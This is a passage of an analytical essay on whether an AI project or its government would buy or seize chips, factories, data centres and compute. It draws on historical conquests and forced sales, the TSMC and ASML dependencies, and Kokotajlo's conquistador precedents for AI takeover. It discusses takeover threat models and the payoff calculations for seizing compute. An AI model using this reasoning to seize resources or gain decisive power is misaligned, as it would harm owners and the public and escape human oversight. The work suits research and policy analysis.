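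Their data on treaties and battles broadly fit this. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Another summary, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, says the mostly peaceful period ended in about 1830. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* reports that the US Army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes with Native Americans by the end of the century.

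Reason's summary dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, but The American Conservative dates it to the end of the Civil War in 1865. If the later date is right, the army can't explain why battles had already overtaken treaties by then. The treaty count is also an incomplete measure, because the absence of treaties after 1871 partly reflects a change of procedure. Congress ended treaty-making that year, partly because the House of Representatives disliked paying for agreements that only the Senate approved, but the government went on acquiring land by statute and presidential order.

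The United States grew stronger relative to Native nations over its first century. The early republic had little money and almost no army, and it feared that Native nations would ally with European powers. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that it would be cheaper to send soldiers against American squatters than to fight an Indian war for their benefit. The country's population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Squatters gained votes, and from 1830 Congress repeatedly gave them the first right to buy land they had occupied illegally.

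Clear property rights gave less protection than the model suggests. The Cherokee farmed settled land, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. President Andrew Jackson still pressed for their removal. According to the history writer Pruitt, Jackson concluded nearly 70 removal treaties with Native nations by threatening to withhold payments or to take legal and military action. In 1835, a group of Cherokee signed away 7 million acres for $5 million and land farther west. Most Cherokee opposed the treaty, and the army later forced them to leave.

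Many treaties counted as trade were forced sales, or worse. For this reason, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) reject the choice between raid and trade in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, which includes threats and settlement that drives away game or spreads disease. The Native nation decides how much to resist, the settlers offer payment, and the nation either accepts or goes to war. The settlers use violence to lower the price, and use more when resistance is harder for the nation. Activists who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the payment.

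They also find that war is less likely if the land is worth a lot of money to the settlers and the nation depends on the settlers' economy. A simplified version without the early violence shows why. Let V be the land's value to the settlers, B its value to the nation, and p the settlers' chance of winning a war. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a dollar from the settlers is worth to the nation. The nation accepts a payment M if γM ≥ (1 − p)B, and the settlers will pay it if M ≤ (1 − p)V. Both conditions can hold only if γV ≥ B. With V = 100 and B = 60, the two sides can make a deal if γ is 0.8, but they fight if it is 0.5. The settlers' chance of winning affects the price but not whether a deal is possible.

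Native American nations also had only one lawful buyer for their land. An act of 1790 required a federal treaty for any sale, so a nation could not offer its land to a competing buyer, whereas ASML could offer its machines to the runner-up in AI. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested how military strength affected treaty terms and concluded that the US government used its superior strength to pay less.

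The United States had paid about $800 million for Native land by the 20th century, according to *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay from the Independent Institute that takes the figure from Anderson and McChesney. Some of these sales were very poor deals for the sellers. In 1851, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, when the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. The government then failed to pay as promised.

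### Nutmeg from the Banda Islands

The Dutch East India Company could buy nutmeg without fighting, but it wanted to be the only buyer. In the early 17th century, nearly all the nutmeg and mace on the world market came from the Banda Islands, in present-day Indonesia, where about 15,000 people lived. As long as other merchants could buy there, the company had to compete with them in the islands and in Europe.

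From 1602, Dutch captains persuaded some of the islands' leading men to sign contracts promising to sell only to the Dutch. The islanders had good reason to ignore these promises. They depended on imported food and wanted cloth, which Javanese, Malay and later English traders often supplied on better terms. No court had authority over both sides. The company treated sales to others as breaches of contract and tried to stop them by building forts. In 1609, islanders killed a Dutch admiral who had come to build one.

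In 1621, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, governor-general of the Dutch East India Company, invaded the Banda Islands with more than 1,500 soldiers. His forces conquered the largest island and executed more than 40 of its leaders. They killed, starved, enslaved or drove out most of the islands' people, leaving perhaps a thousand. The company divided the nutmeg groves into plots and gave them to Dutch planters, who used enslaved workers and had to sell the crop to the company at a price it set.

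Coen destroyed most of the workforce, a loss that should make up a large part of d, the share of value lost in capture in the buy-or-take condition. The loss didn't deter him because the trees survived and the company could bring in other workers, some of whom learned from captive Bandanese how to tend the trees. L, the future supply that a taker forfeits, was small too, since the company no longer needed to buy from the islanders.

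Nobody with enough power to protect the owners wanted to do so. English traders had an alliance with one of the smaller islands but couldn't stop the invasion. The Dutch state had given the company the right to wage war in Asia. The company's directors objected to Coen's severity but kept what he had taken. The Dutch monopoly weakened only when Britain occupied the islands during its wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France and took seedlings to its own colonies. Once nutmeg grew elsewhere, the islands were no longer a bottleneck.

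### Trade and taxes in Bengal

The English East India Company tried force in Bengal long before it succeeded. It wanted cotton and silk cloth, and saltpetre for gunpowder. In 1686, it went to war with the Mughal Empire to get better trading terms. The Company lost, paid a fine and asked for permission to trade again. In 1717, the emperor let it trade in Bengal free of customs duties for a small annual payment.

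The Mughal empire was breaking up into provinces whose rulers fought each other and borrowed from powerful bankers. The East India Company built up an army of mostly Indian soldiers, at first largely to fight the French. In 1757, about 3,000 of its troops defeated the much larger army of Bengal's ruler at Plassey, helped by a secret deal with one of his commanders. After the company won another victory in 1764, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The company had paid for access while the Mughal state could punish it, and took control after the state became too weak to do so.

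Before 1765, the East India Company paid for Bengal's goods mainly with silver from Europe. Afterwards, it could buy them with taxes it collected in Bengal, and its shipments of silver there largely stopped. If the company collected 100 in taxes and spent 40 of it on cloth, each sale might look like a purchase because the weavers were paid. But the money had been seized from Bengal, which as a whole got nothing in return for the cloth.

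The sales also became less free. The company's agents pressed weavers to accept advances and then made them deliver cloth for less than other buyers would have paid. A weaver who objected had to complain to officials who depended on the company.

The company now resembled the single taker in Thompson's model, which does best in the long run by leaving people enough to keep producing, but it behaved less patiently. A famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps millions of people, while the company went on collecting most of its taxes. Many of its employees hoped to make a fortune in a few years and go home, so they had less reason than the shareholders to protect Bengal's future output. By 1772, the company was so short of cash that it needed a loan from the British government, which imposed more control over it the following year.

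### Louisiana and the Mexican north

The United States paid France $15 million for Louisiana in 1803 and Mexico the same sum for its northern territories in 1848. France could have refused to sell, but Mexico signed the treaty while American troops occupied its capital.

The United States originally wanted only New Orleans from France. Farmers west of the Appalachian Mountains sent their crops through its port, and in 1802 a Spanish official, still in charge during the transfer of Louisiana to France, ended their right to store goods there. Some American senators wanted to seize the city. President Jefferson sent envoys to buy it, and the French government surprised them by offering all of Louisiana.

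France was much stronger than the United States in Europe but weak in America. Its army in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had suffered heavy losses from yellow fever and from fighting people who had freed themselves from slavery. France also expected a war with Britain, whose navy could cut Louisiana off. If a territory is worth 100 to its owner, but the owner sees an 80% chance of losing it, the lowest price the owner would accept is 20. France could have refused to sell Louisiana, but it accepted a low price because it doubted that it could enforce its claim.

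The people living in Louisiana had no part in the sale. Most of the land belonged to Native nations, and France mainly sold its claim to be the only outside power entitled to acquire it from them. The United States then had to get the land from those nations, by the same mixture of treaties and force that it used elsewhere.

In 1845, President James Polk sent an envoy to Mexico with authority to pay at least $25 million for California and New Mexico, but the Mexican government refused to receive him. Polk then ordered troops into territory that both countries claimed, and war broke out in 1846. Mexico's hold on its north was already weak, partly because of Comanche and Apache raids. In the peace treaty of 1848, Mexico gave up its claim to Texas and ceded a vast area to the west. The United States paid $15 million and took over up to $3.25 million in debts that Mexico owed to American citizens.

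Mexico refused to sell, so Polk had to choose between taking the land by force and going without it. He also expected a shorter war. The Mexican-American War killed about 13,000 Americans and cost the United States about $100 million, far more than Polk had offered for the land. Whether the transfer was a compelled purchase or a seizure depends on whether one regards the $15 million the United States paid as a real price or a token. The United States could perhaps have paid nothing, but paying made it easier for a Mexican government to sign the treaty and ended an expensive occupation.

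| Transfer to the United States | Area (million acres) | Payment | Cents per acre | Could the owner safely refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French claim to Louisiana, 1803 | 530 | $15 million | 3 | Yes, but it might have lost the territory to Britain |
| Cherokee land, 1835 | 7 | $5 million, plus land farther west | 71, plus the land | No |
| Northern Mexico, 1848 | 339 | $15 million, plus up to $3.25 million in debts | 4–5 | No |
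| Santee Sioux land, 1851 | 24 | $1.41 million, not fully paid | 6 at most | Doubtful |

A high price does not prove that an owner was willing to sell. The most voluntary of these sales had the lowest price per acre, and the Cherokee received the highest for a transfer that most of them opposed. The prices are not fully comparable, because the land differed in quality and France sold a weaker right than the other sellers did.

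### Trading on credit with stronger caravans

Advances helped the English company control Bengal's weavers, but they helped weak producers in west central Africa avoid robbery. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), the study behind Thompson's case of payment in advance, examines villages in the interior in the second half of the 19th century. Caravans of typically 70 or 80 people came to obtain ivory, beeswax and rubber for export from the coast. They controlled the supply of guns, could pick weak villages to attack and could leave before anyone caught them. The villages had no common government to protect them, and refusing to trade with a violent caravan wouldn't stop it from coming back.

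As in Thompson's version, the villages kept little worth stealing and traded on credit. Caravans handed over cloth, tobacco or alcohol first and came back later for ivory or rubber, which the villagers collected in the meantime. Villagers often took months or years to repay in full, which kept their stocks low. They also consumed much of the advance before the caravan could take it back. A caravan that had lent to a village also had a reason to protect it from other caravans.

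Trading on credit worked less well for villages whose wealth was livestock or enslaved people, which raiders could take at once. Suppose plundering such a village yields 35, while the goods it would supply on credit are worth 50 on delivery. A caravan then trades only if its discount factor is above 0.7. Leeson argues that these villages made peaceful caravans pay tribute to cover losses from the violent ones. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the credit trade at 45, 10 more than plunder, so it would pay up to 10 in tribute. If a quarter of caravans plunder and the village loses 24 in each raid, a tribute of 8 from each of the others covers the loss. If half plunder, the village would need 24 from each peaceful caravan, which is more than they would pay.

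Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. The travellers rarely mention credit in the first half of the century but often do in the second, after Portugal banned the slave trade from Angola and exports shifted to ivory, wax and rubber. That fits his argument, since credit protects rubber still in the forest from theft better than it protects people from capture. But hunters and rubber gatherers might have wanted advances anyway, because their work took months. The reports show that credit was common, but they are weaker evidence that people used it to prevent robbery.

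Credit could also provide an excuse for violence. When one chief failed to repay a trader, the trader seized ten men and ten goats. Even so, the caravans usually had to leave and come back, whereas the English company stayed in Bengal and controlled the officials. Advances protect a producer much better when the lender can't take over the place where the producer works.

A finished AI data centre already exists and could be seized, like a village's cattle, while memory that a factory will make next year still has to be produced, more like rubber that no one has yet collected from the forest.

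### Cotton bought freely but grown by force

British cotton mills mostly bought their raw material in an open market. In the late 1850s, about three-quarters of it came from the United States. Merchants in Liverpool paid the market price, and American sellers were free to refuse it, but enslaved people were forced to grow most of the American crop.

The United States also used coercion to obtain the land. Pruitt writes that Jackson's removal treaties opened about 25 million acres in the South to white settlement and slavery. British buyers did not need to seize land or enslave anyone, because American governments and planters had already done so. Britain abolished slavery in most of its own empire in the 1830s, but its mills still benefited from a larger and probably cheaper supply of cotton than free workers on land bought from willing sellers would have provided.

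Britain lost an essential input, Southern cotton, during the American Civil War. From 1861, the Southern states held back cotton to force Britain to support them, and the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. The price of cotton in Liverpool roughly quadrupled by 1864, and hundreds of thousands of people in Britain's cotton districts needed relief. Britain had the world's strongest navy but did not use it to break the blockade.

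Britain had several reasons to stay out of the American Civil War. Its mills had begun the war with large stocks, and higher prices drew more cotton from India, Egypt and Brazil. A war with the Union would have endangered Canada, British shipping and imports of American grain, and many people in Britain opposed helping a slaveholding state. These drawbacks of war belong under F, qP and L in the buy-or-take condition, and together they outweighed a cotton price four times as high. Cotton free of coercion was hard to buy even from the other suppliers, since Britain ruled India by force and Brazil still had slavery.

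A leading AI project could similarly buy electricity or minerals from a willing seller who had seized the land they came from. The project itself would use no force, but it would be paying for the results of a seizure.

### Small forces and large empires

Kokotajlo used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that a small group can take over a much larger society. He was answering a claim he had heard from Christiano and others, that anyone who took over the world would need more power than everyone else combined. On that view, a group would have to start out as powerful as a major country or grow much faster than the rest of the world.

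Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and conquered the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually commanding about a thousand European soldiers, captured major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. Kokotajlo attributed their success largely to technology and strategy, and took this as a sign that even a moderate technological lead might be enough for a takeover. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

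One reader objected that disease had destroyed the American empires. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population during the war, and an epidemic probably helped start the civil war that divided the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. Those victories show that conquest was possible without an epidemic, but the Portuguese captured ports and islands and never ruled an empire as large as the Incas'. They also failed to take Aden in 1513, so they could not close the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again reaching Europe by that route.

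Local allies are a more serious difficulty for Kokotajlo's argument. By his own estimate, they made up 98% of Cortés's army. A large coalition defeated the Aztecs, not a few hundred Spaniards, and most of its members had their own reasons to fight. This partly supports the claim Kokotajlo was attacking, because the winning side was not small. But the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies, and that outcome is what matters for his argument. A leader might need only enough power to direct a coalition at the right moment.

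Another participant in the discussion argued that a conqueror must leave forces behind and can't easily recruit the people it conquers. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés soon sent armies of local soldiers against neighbouring peoples. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read more history and still held the same overall opinion.

The conquerors of Mexico and Peru wanted gold, land and labour, and both empires already had systems for collecting tribute and assigning compulsory work. The Spaniards could take over those systems without understanding every local trade. The Spanish crown was too far away to restrain them and had good reason to reward success. Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba, who sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited his men, and the king later made him governor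 of the territory he had conquered.

### Selected cases, different goods and stronger owners

In 1528, Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men to conquer the region, and four of them survived. He too had steel, horses and guns, but few people would choose his expedition as a precedent for AI takeover. Three famous victories could come from four attempts, a success rate of 75%, or from sixty, a rate of 5%. Kokotajlo's examples show that such conquests can happen, but knowing how often they succeed requires counting the failures as well.

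Histories leave out most peaceful purchases, such as merchants' routine purchases of nutmeg, cloth and cotton. Anderson and McChesney's data are more useful here because they count treaties as well as battles, but they don't distinguish treaties signed under threat from those signed freely.

The goods seized in these conquests were also easier to keep than most of what an AI project needs. Land stays valuable after its owners have gone, and a nutmeg tree can bear fruit for decades. A captured chip factory would still need its staff and foreign suppliers, so the occupied industrial economies of the 20th century are a closer comparison.

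The East India companies bought goods, commanded armies and governed territory, roles that now belong to different organisations. Their home states permitted all of this by charter. No AI company has such a charter, so the East India companies' conquests are better precedents for a state, or for a company acting with a state's forces, than for a private laboratory.

States and courts usually protect today's owners too. A foreign power that attacked ASML's factories would be attacking the Netherlands, a member of NATO. TSMC has no such guarantee, because no treaty commits the United States to defend Taiwan. And if a company's own government tried to take its machines, the company would depend on that state's courts. The Cherokee also depended on the courts of the state that was removing them, and the army removed them even though the Supreme Court had ruled in their favour.

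## Whether captured chips, factories and data centres keep their value

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argued that a ruthless invader can profit from a conquered industrial society. Many scholars had expected nationalism to produce strikes, sabotage and slow work until the country cost more to hold than it yielded. Liberman replied that people resist less when the occupier punishes them harshly enough, and that modern life makes them easier to control. Few grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving.

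In terms of the buy-or-take condition, he asked how large d is, the share of value lost in capture. He left out the fighting itself (F) and other states' responses (qP).

### What Germany got out of occupied Europe

His strongest case is the German occupation of western Europe from 1940 to 1944. Germany charged France for the cost of the occupation, at first 400 million francs a day. That was far more than the troops needed, and The Wilson Quarterly (2008) notes that the German authorities couldn't spend it all. They used the money to buy French goods, at an exchange rate that overvalued the German mark by at least 50%. As in Bengal after 1765, the occupiers paid local sellers with money taken from the sellers' own country.

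*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts France's payments to Germany at 37% of French output in 1941 and 55% in 1943. Over the whole occupation, they added up to 111% of France's 1939 output. These figures leave out looting, but they also somewhat overstate the burden because official output figures miss a large black market.

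Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, but Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. Liberman estimates that, overall, an unwilling conquered country is worth about half as much to the conqueror as a committed ally.

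Germany did much worse in the east, where it mostly plundered. According to the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, the western economies kept working because they produced for the German war effort, while plunder in eastern Europe and the Balkans led to partisan warfare and economic collapse. A chip factory is among the hardest industrial assets to plunder, so an occupier would have to keep it producing, as Germany did in the west.

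Even there, output fell, which Liberman attributed to a shortage of raw materials rather than to resistance. One episode shows how such shortages affect complex products. In 1941 and 1942, Germany tried to get French and Dutch companies to supply its army directly. The attempts failed once the companies had used up their stocks of materials and spare parts, because subcontractors did not deliver components and the railways could not carry them, according to *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019), a historical blog post that draws on later research. Germany found it easier to move machines and workers to its own factories. Other research summarised by Scherner and White shows that occupied Europe supplied more weapons than historians once believed, so the failures can't have been general. But they happened in economies that Germany controlled almost completely,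 and no conqueror of Taiwan would control as much of the chip supply chain.

Liberman also studied Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, and Soviet rule in eastern Europe. He concluded that conquest was unprofitable in Belgium and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and blamed the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. In *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, the international relations scholar Alex Danchev found Liberman's idea of profit misleadingly narrow. Germany lost both world wars, Japan lost its empire, and the Soviet Union ended up in a ruinous arms race, as Liberman himself acknowledged. His figures are useful for estimating what survives capture, but are of little use in deciding whether a government should start a war.

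### Why Brooks expected a lower return

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted that Liberman had refuted the assumption that conquered populations inevitably resist. But he objected that Liberman's sample contains only countries that an invader managed to conquer and hold. A population that gives in easily during a war may also give in easily under occupation. Britain in 1940 might have been much harder to exploit than France, but it is not in the sample because Germany never conquered it.

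He also thought the only case after 1945 was the weakest. The Soviet Union took a great deal out of East Germany at first, but by the 1980s it was paying to keep its empire. In 1988, a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting the subsidies to eastern European allies at $17 billion a year.

Brooks's main argument is that factories now tend to make only part of a product, which makes them less valuable to an invader. Suppose an invader captures a plant that makes car transmissions, while the engines, body panels and suspension come from other countries. To make cars, the invader must build the missing factories, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad. It could sell the transmissions instead, but the carmaker that used to buy them will look for a safer supplier and won't invest in a plant it may never get back, so the plant will soon be outdated.

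An occupier also loses value that depends on people's knowledge. The most skilled people are often the ones best able to leave, and machines are worth less without the staff who know how to run them. Investors won't finance risky new products in a place where the ruler can confiscate the proceeds. The occupier also has to supervise people whose work it can't easily judge, and close supervision tends to discourage new ideas. Brooks conceded that none of these arguments is decisive alone. He derived them mostly by reasoning, because there had been hardly any occupations of knowledge-based economies to study.

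Liberman's argument implies that most engineers at a captured chip factory would go back to work under a sufficiently brutal occupier, and that output would depend on whether materials kept arriving. Brooks's argument implies that the materials would stop arriving, and that the factory would fall behind even if they kept coming. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Liberman himself attributed falling output in occupied Europe to a shortage of inputs.

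Brooks's argument applies less well to chips, because nobody can quickly replace TSMC. He assumed that the carmaker could find transmissions elsewhere, and he allowed that an invader could charge a high price if the carmaker couldn't. A conqueror who kept TSMC's plants running could therefore set terms for most of the AI industry, at least until others had built new plants.

### A factory that depends on the outside world

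Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He said an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and help diagnosing faults. Taiwan's intelligence chief made much the same argument to parliament that autumn. Both had an interest in being believed, since the argument could help deter an invasion. But the factories do depend on this foreign support, and would even if nobody in Taiwan resisted.

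The staff of a captured chip factory would also have power. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand production steps. If each of a thousand steps succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips survive, but at 99.9% only 37% do. An engineer could ruin most of the output by being slightly careless, and a supervisor would struggle to distinguish that from bad luck. Liberman would presumably answer that the occupier can punish a whole team for poor results or reward it for good ones. That might work for a mature product, but it seems less promising when the engineers are developing the next generation of chips and nobody knows what results to expect.

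ASML may also be able to shut down its machines remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the company had assured Dutch officials it could do this to its extreme ultraviolet machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML and TSMC declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown would work after an attacker had cut Taiwan's communications, or whether Chinese engineers could reverse it. The machines also need frequent maintenance and parts from ASML. Withholding these would take longer to have an effect but wouldn't depend on a connection.

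At least one owner has remotely disabled equipment seized in wartime, though it was simpler than AI hardware. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm equipment, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. CNN reported that the dealer tracked some of them to Chechnya and locked them remotely, but the thieves could still sell the parts.

A broken lithography machine would also have some value, because engineers could take it apart. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced working chips. Several dozen captured machines might save such a team a lot of time. But this benefit would come years after the invasion, and a state could pursue it more cheaply by hiring people and buying used parts, as the Shenzhen team did.

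Published analyses of an invasion of Taiwan mostly concern the fighting and the damage to the world economy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a war game in 2023 that simulated an invasion 24 times. China failed to take Taiwan in most of the games, although every side suffered heavy losses. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants so that China would have less to gain.

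Even undamaged factories in Taiwan might soon lack electricity after capture, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' worth of liquefied gas, its main fuel for power stations. Suppose capture destroys 90% of a factory's value. In the earlier example, where the input is worth 100 and costs 60, buying then yields a net gain of 40, while taking yields only 10 even if force costs nothing and nobody retaliates. If the owner won't sell, taking still yields that 10, minus the cost of a war.

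### Nexperia and the control of one link

A 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, which involved no fighting, showed what happens when different governments control different stages of a product's manufacture. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company. It makes more than 110 billion simple components a year, such as diodes and transistors, which sell for about two cents each on average. Nearly every car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia produces most of its wafers, the discs of silicon that hold the components, in Hamburg and Manchester. It then sends about 70% of its products to China, mainly to its plant in Dongguan, for cutting and packaging.

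The United States put Wingtech on its list of restricted companies in December 2024. According to court documents, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to be exempt from such restrictions. On 29 September, Washington extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods, which let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared the company's knowledge and production capacity would leave Europe.

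Nexperia's European executives also went to court. On 7 October, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which handles disputes about company management, suspended Zhang and gave an administrator control of nearly all Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. The judges cited signs of a conflict of interest. Zhang had pressed Nexperia to order $200 million of wafers from another company he controlled, although Nexperia needed only $70–80 million worth. Wingtech denied wrongdoing and called the intervention politically motivated.

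On 4 October, China banned exports of finished components from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The Dutch authorities now had a say over the headquarters and the European factories, but most of the products were stuck in Dongguan. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that the disruption would reduce its annual operating profit by about ¥150 billion, or roughly $1 billion. Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop production, and the parts maker Bosch reduced working hours. Replacements for Nexperia's products exist, but carmakers have to test each one first, which can take months.

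The Chinese operation then told its staff they could disregard instructions from the Netherlands. In late October, headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese operation, saying it had not paid for them. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended during it. By then, the two halves of the company were operating largely separately. The Chinese side was arranging supply from domestic wafer makers, and the European side was looking for more packaging capacity outside China.

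Neither government acquired anything. The minister had a veto, the administrator had votes, and China had an export ban. Either side could stop production alone, but turning a Hamburg wafer into a finished component required the consent of both.

This largely fits Brooks's transmission factory example, including the search for other suppliers. But the losses show that he overestimated how much substitutes would help in the short run. If the lack of a two-cent component that several companies make can close a car factory, a government that seized one stage of AI chip production could do much greater harm. It would still have to bargain for the other stages before it had any chips to use.

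Dutch law gave the government and the court power over the company's management within days. That power did not extend to China, where local managers controlled the plant and the workforce and had their own government's support. A state that seized an AI supplier's headquarters could likewise fail to gain control of its factories abroad.

### Raw materials and power

Captured raw materials keep more of their value because producing them requires fewer partners. In April 2024, the M23 rebel group captured the mines at Rubaya, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which produce about 15% of the world's coltan. This ore is refined into tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. Miners there work mostly with hand tools, so production could continue under new rulers. United Nations experts estimated that the rebels earned at least $800,000 a month by taxing production and trade. This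 resembles the limited taking in Thompson's model, since the rebels left the miners enough to keep working.

The ore still had to reach a refinery. Smugglers took much of it to Rwanda and mixed it with local ore, which hid its origin from buyers. A captor could hardly pass off TSMC's most advanced processors as another company's.

Retreating owners can destroy a mine or oilfield as well. Germany captured the Soviet oilfields at Maikop in 1942 but got almost no oil from them, because Soviet engineers had wrecked the wells. The power supply, which an AI project needs as much as minerals, is more fragile than a mine or oilfield. Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. It stopped supplying electricity that September, after repeated damage to the lines connecting it to the grid.

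### A host state that keeps the machines

A data centre is more valuable to capture than a chip factory because the difficult manufacturing is already done. A state could seize a foreign-owned data centre on its own territory without invading another country. It would then hold the chips, memory, networks, cooling equipment and buildings, usually connected to a power grid it already controls. It could use them for its own research or to run AI models that anyone can download.

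A project that seized a data centre would lack the owner's engineers, the manufacturer's repairs and the next generation of chips. It would also lack the owner's best models if the owner had deleted or encrypted them in time. If not, the captured models might be worth more than the building. Nvidia's processors would be the easiest to use, because many engineers outside the company know them. Google's own chips depend more on Google's software and staff.

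The owner of a seized site might not be able to switch off the hardware. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about its chips in the summer of 2025, the company said publicly that the chips had no kill switches or back doors. If that is true, the owner could delete software and refuse service, but the processors would keep working.

Captured chips would fail gradually. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had required a new chip, Meta would have had to replace about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, a captor without replacements would still have 83% of its chips working after two years and 75% after three, and it could use parts from broken machines to repair others.

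Russia has tried something similar with aircraft. After Western sanctions ended their leases in 2022, Russian airlines kept more than 400 foreign-owned planes, worth about $10 billion. Manufacturers stopped supplying parts and support, but the airlines kept most of the planes flying by dismantling some for spares and importing parts through other countries. From 2023, Russian insurers paid several of the owners with help from state funds, which turned part of the seizure into a forced sale. However, an airliner can fly for 25 years, much longer than an AI chip stays useful.

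How much a host loses by seizing a site depends on how much of the site's compute it was already getting. Suppose a site holds 100 units of compute and grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the world total. If the host cooperates, it gets the use of a tenth of the site, which is 10 units now and 25 after a year. If it seizes the site, it gets all 100 units at once, but loses 9% of them a year and receives no more. Seizure gives it more compute for a little over two years, and cooperation gives it more after that. A patient host would therefore cooperate, but one that believed the next two years would be decisive might seize the site.

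This leaves out how the owner's government would respond. Most states that host American data centres also depend on the United States for weapons, finance or protection, so a state that seized one could lose much more than future chips.

### A fifth of the world's compute becomes a twentieth

Suppose a project seizes 20% of the world's compute and can't add to it. The seized machines will make up 10% of the total once world compute has doubled, and 5% once it has doubled again, even if they all still work as well as before.

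Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during 2025. At that rate it doubles about every seven and a half months, so the fall from 20% to 5% would take 15 months. The sales projected for 2026 would multiply the total by 2.5, a slightly slower rate. The last row of the table shows the case in which a war over Taiwan stops 90% of the new supply.

| Growth of world compute | Seized share after one year | After two years | Time until it falls to 5% |
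|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year, as in 2025 | 6.7% | 2.2% | 15 months |
| Grows 2.5-fold each year, as projected for 2026 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 18 months |
| As in the row above, but with 90% of new supply lost | 17% | 13% | 45 months |

Twenty per cent of the world's AI compute is a large amount to seize. If the distribution of recent deliveries is a guide, all the countries outside the United States and China together host only about 18%. Only the American government could take 20% from data centres on its own soil.

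A seized stock's falling share of the world's compute matters most to a project in a race. To stay ahead of its competitors, the project needs a large share each year, so the stock would help it only briefly. But a government that wants to run a surveillance system or a fleet of drones needs a certain amount of compute, regardless of how much others have, and the same machines could do more each year as algorithms improve. If Kokotajlo is right that a few months can settle who dominates, whoever seized compute at the start of those months might not care what it was worth afterwards.

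The last row also shows that an invader could gain from capturing TSMC's factories even if it couldn't run them. If Huawei, which doesn't rely on TSMC, could maintain its output while everyone else's fell by 90%, its share of new AI chips would rise from roughly 6% to nearly 40%. China would then fall behind the United States more slowly, though it would still have far less compute, because most existing computing hardware is in the United States, and it would bear much of the damage to the world economy.

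## Compulsion by the project's own government

The American government could gain control of more compute at home than any invader could capture abroad, because most of the world's AI compute is under American law. An AI company can't order anyone to hand over chips, but it may gain a great deal if its government does so for it.

A government can force a rival to rent out compute that it would otherwise refuse to. In the earlier example, a trailing lab feared losing the race and would not rent out a million accelerators for less than $4.28 an hour each, but an hour was worth only $4 to the leader. A government could order the rental at a market rate of, say, $3. The trailing lab would then receive $26.3 billion a year for machines it wouldn't have rented out for less than $37.5 billion. A government can also move a project to the front of the queue for memory or a grid connection, where the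 project may otherwise wait years however much it offers to pay.

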